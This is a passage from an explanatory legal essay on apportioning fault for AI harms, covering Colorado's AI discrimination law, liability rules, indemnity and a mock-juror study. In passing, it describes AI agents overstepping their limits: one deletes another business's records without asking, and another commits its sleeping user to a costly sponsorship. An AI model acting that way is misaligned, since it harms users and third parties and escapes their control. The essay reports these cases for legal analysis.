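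Suppose a vendor sells a tool for hiring shop assistants and a retailer uses it to choose managers for promotion. If the vendor never advertised or agreed to that use, only the retailer is liable under this section. The case is harder if the retailer used the tool as sold, the vendor's tests had shown that it marked down applicants with career breaks, and the retailer's own figures had shown the same thing for a year. Both were at fault, and the statute gives no formula for deciding what percentage of the fault belongs to each.

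The rule also does not apply to federal claims, which make up much of *Mobley*. The rule's reach in medicine is uncertain. The law exempts FDA-regulated devices and most hospital decisions from its other main sections, but the list of exemptions does not mention section 6-1-1707.

The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a legal challenge by xAI might delay it, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date in late November. The attorney general's detailed rules were still a draft in October. The attorney general had said the office would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that companies had only this non-binding promise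 of lenient enforcement. The promise would not protect anyone from a discrimination suit by an applicant.

### Who bears the loss when a defendant can't pay

How much an injured person receives depends partly on how the jury divides fault. In *Webb*, for example, the jury assigned 49% to Johns-Manville and 18% to its asbestos broker. The amount also depends on two rules, one about the injured person's own fault and one about defendants who can't pay.

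Suppose the pharmacy customer who took too much acetaminophen has suffered a $100,000 injury. A jury puts 10% of the fault on her for ignoring the packet, 70% on the pharmacy and 20% on the model's developer. Under comparative fault, the court deducts her 10% and awards her $90,000. Many states would give her nothing if her share reached 50% or 51%. A few still apply contributory negligence, under which she would get nothing even if her share were only 1%.

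Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the plaintiff can collect the whole $90,000 from either defendant, and whichever pays more than its share can try to recover the excess from the other. If both companies are solvent, she gets the same amount under either rule. The table shows how much she gets if the pharmacy goes bankrupt and pays nothing.

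| Rule | Both can pay | The pharmacy can't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $90,000 | $20,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Joint and several liability, but only for a defendant with at least 51% of the fault | $90,000 | $20,000 |
| Several liability, with the missing share divided among the others in proportion to fault | $90,000 | $66,667 |

In the last row, the customer and the developer split the pharmacy's missing $70,000 in proportion to their shares of the fault, which were 10% and 20%. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who tested some of these rules on mock jurors, found that American law uses this method much more often than an equal split.

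Somebody has to bear the loss, and joint and several liability puts it on the developer, which, unlike the customer, could have asked the pharmacy for proof of insurance before selling it access. This can seem harsh, because the developer pays four and a half times its share. A developer with thousands of small deployers would also in effect insure them all, and might respond by refusing to serve the smallest.

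The 51% threshold is a compromise, but it means that one percentage point of fault can greatly change how much the customer receives. If the jury assigned 50% to the developer and 40% to the bankrupt pharmacy, she would receive $50,000. If it moved one point from the pharmacy to the developer, she would receive $90,000.

Colorado's new law does not create joint and several liability beyond what existing law allows, and the state's ordinary rule for injury cases is several liability, under which each defendant pays only its own share of the damages. A rejected applicant could therefore be unable to collect most of an award if the court assigns most of the fault to a start-up that has since closed.

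### Contracts that move the cost

The defendants can also change who pays the damages through an indemnity clause, in which one company promises to cover another's liability. Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and puts 60% of the fault on the vendor and 40% on the employer. An indemnity clause could require one of them to pay the other's share as well.

| Contract | Vendor finally pays | Employer finally pays |
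|---|---|---|
| No indemnity clause | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| The employer indemnifies the vendor | $0 | $100,000 |
| The vendor indemnifies the employer | $100,000 | $0 |

As long as everyone can pay, the applicant receives the same amount in every row, but the rows differ in how much each company gains by preventing the next case. If the vendor could have avoided the discrimination by spending $15,000 on retraining, doing so would have saved it money overall in the first row but cost more than it saved in the second.

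Indemnity can be useful when it puts the whole cost on whichever company is better able to prevent the harm. Nguyen and colleagues go further and regard the split between developer and deployer as mainly a matter for contracts, because both are likely to be corporations that can negotiate. That is realistic for Workday and a large employer, but not for a pharmacy with three branches that clicks to accept a developer's standard terms.

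In Colorado, section 6-1-1707 voids any contract clause that protects a vendor or an employer from damages for its own discriminatory acts or omissions, so the split in the example returns to $60,000 and $40,000. Holland & Knight (2026) warned that the change calls for an immediate review of contracts with AI vendors.

Despite the ban, a vendor that has met its documentation duties can still get an indemnity for uses it did not intend. Either company can buy insurance, though an insurer may charge more for an untested tool. The vendor may also raise its prices, but it would still pay less after a verdict if its share of the fault were smaller. The ban covers only discrimination, so the pharmacy and its model's developer could still agree that the pharmacy pays for every overdose.

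### Blaming the AI itself

A rule of relative fault depends on juries or judges assigning the percentages sensibly. People sometimes blame an AI system as if it were a person, but an AI system can't be a defendant or pay damages. Nguyen and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment, recording their predictions and methods in advance, to find out where that blame goes.

The mock jurors were 199 Americans recruited online. Each received two of four invented cases, all involving a $100,000 loss. In one, the owners of an electronics shop and a restaurant share a web server. The restaurant owner asks an AI agent to fix his slow website. The agent finds the server full and, without asking, deletes old order records, most of them the shop's. The shop owner had twice ignored advice to back up his data. The other cases concerned a cloned voice in a fake kidnapping, a dangerous weight-loss plan and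 a leaked book manuscript.

The participants worked in three stages:

1. They divided the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that built and ran it, and the AI system itself.
2. They learned that an AI system is not a legal person, and divided the fault again among the other three.
3. They learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and divided the fault once more while a calculator displayed the result.

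Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks for both cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI system at least once. Participants did this far more often when the company's product had clearly contributed to the loss. They blamed the AI in about 40% of answers on the leaked manuscript and 37% on the deleted records, compared with 16% on the kidnapping and 10% on the weight-loss plan.

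In the second stage, participants had to reassign the AI's share. Three participants who had first given identical answers about the manuscript (10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI) reassigned it differently. The last two columns apply the rules from the pharmacy example, assuming that the user has no money.

| Participant | Victim | Company | User | Victim receives under several liability | Victim receives under joint and several liability |
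|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The first participant moved all of the AI's 15% to the company. The second increased everyone else's share proportionally. The third moved blame onto the victim and the user and reduced the company's share.

Nguyen and colleagues call blame that moves to the victim or the user "leakage", and they measured it against two standards. The first assumes that the company should absorb the AI's whole share. By that standard, both the second and third participants leaked blame, and leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). The second assumes that the three remaining parties should keep their relative shares. By that standard, only the third participant leaked blame, and leakage occurred in 26 of 95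 answers (27%). This count excludes two answers that had put all the blame on the AI and so had no other shares to scale up.

Which figure is right depends on a legal question that the experiment can't settle. The 73% fits if courts treat an AI system like an employee, whose share of fault the law adds to the employer's, or like a product for which its maker is strictly liable. The 27% is better evidence that people shift blame towards victims and users, because it excludes participants who merely scaled up the other shares. But one participant wrote that if a machine can't be accountable, "its creator should bear the burden".

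Even 27% may not carry over to real trials. The first stage invited people to blame the AI, which a real verdict form would not do. The participants all had university degrees, judged short written summaries and did not deliberate. The experiment also had no control group that divided the fault twice with the AI as an option both times, so some of the change between stages may be ordinary inconsistency.

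The most important limit in applying these results to Colorado is that one company both developed and deployed the AI in every case. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about how jurors would divide fault between a vendor and an employer, or whether they would assign little fault to a distant model developer.

The third stage tested whether people change their findings to get a victim paid. Some participants learned a rule with a sharp threshold, such as the one at 51%. Of their 258 answers, 10 (3.9%) crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among participants who had not heard of it. Pooling the four rules, Nguyen and colleagues estimated that knowing the rule made a finding on the victim's side of the threshold 3.9 percentage points more likely (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6), though no single rule had a clear effect. One participant cut the victim's fault from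 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the victim's compensation, but gave the same reasons as before.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause an indivisible harm. The arithmetic in the table supports this, since the third participant's victim would receive $75,000 instead of $30,000. The rule would not help when all the blame not placed on the company goes to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers, or when the jury finds the company faultless.

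### Other proposals for dividing fault

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) explains that under California's AB 316, a company or person that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself merely by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The law, in force since January 2026, still lets defendants dispute causation or argue that someone else was at fault, and it leaves the split of damages to ordinary law. A vendor could not escape liability by arguing that its software had learned on its own to penalise career breaks, but it could argue that the employer should have noticed.

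Two proposals in Congress would put more of the burden on developers, whereas the RISE Act would make them largely immune when professionals use their products. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. A deployer would be liable as a developer would be if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. This resembles the European rule on modified products, and it suits a defect in the model better than a case where an employer changes nothing and ignores bad results.

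The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The shop owner whose records were deleted could then sue the developer. The effect on safety would depend partly on whether the developer could recover some of the damages from a deployer that had, for example, switched off a request for confirmation.

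*Where Intention Goes* proposes shifting the burden of proof to companies. Its model is Superfund, the American hazardous-waste cleanup law, under which each company that contributed to the pollution is liable and must show that its share was smaller. For foreseeable kinds of harm, the article also proposes that courts presume an AI system was defective unless the company proves that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

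Reversing the burden of proof makes sense when companies hold the test results and logs, as they usually do in a hiring case. It also gives them a reason to keep good records. But under Superfund, courts have often made one polluter pay for a whole site when it could not prove that the damage was divisible. The developer of an open-weight model has no logs of how others used the model, so it might have to pay for a deployer's mistakes because it can't prove the deployer made them. A court could avoid this by reversing the burden only for facts that a company could reasonably have recorded.

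Yao proposes looking at how much of the planning people left to the AI. When a person controls each step, the AI is a tool and ordinary rules on defects and warnings apply. When a person sets the goal and the AI chooses the steps, or the AI gives advice and a person carries it out, Yao would borrow from the law on independent contractors, professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation. When the AI departs from what the user authorised, the closest comparisons are a defective product and an employee who pursues his own business, for which the employer is generally not liable.

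In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorised the agent to contact people, and the interaction log could show whether it sought his approval before committing his money. The test is useful here because it directs the court to the point where the agent departed from its instructions.

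Yao's categories are less useful for dividing the rest of the fault, because they compare the user's part with the AI's, and two companies may have contributed to the AI. The business that built the agent could have blocked any payment until the user confirmed it. The developer of the underlying model could have trained it to ask first, but might not have known that the agent had authority to spend money.
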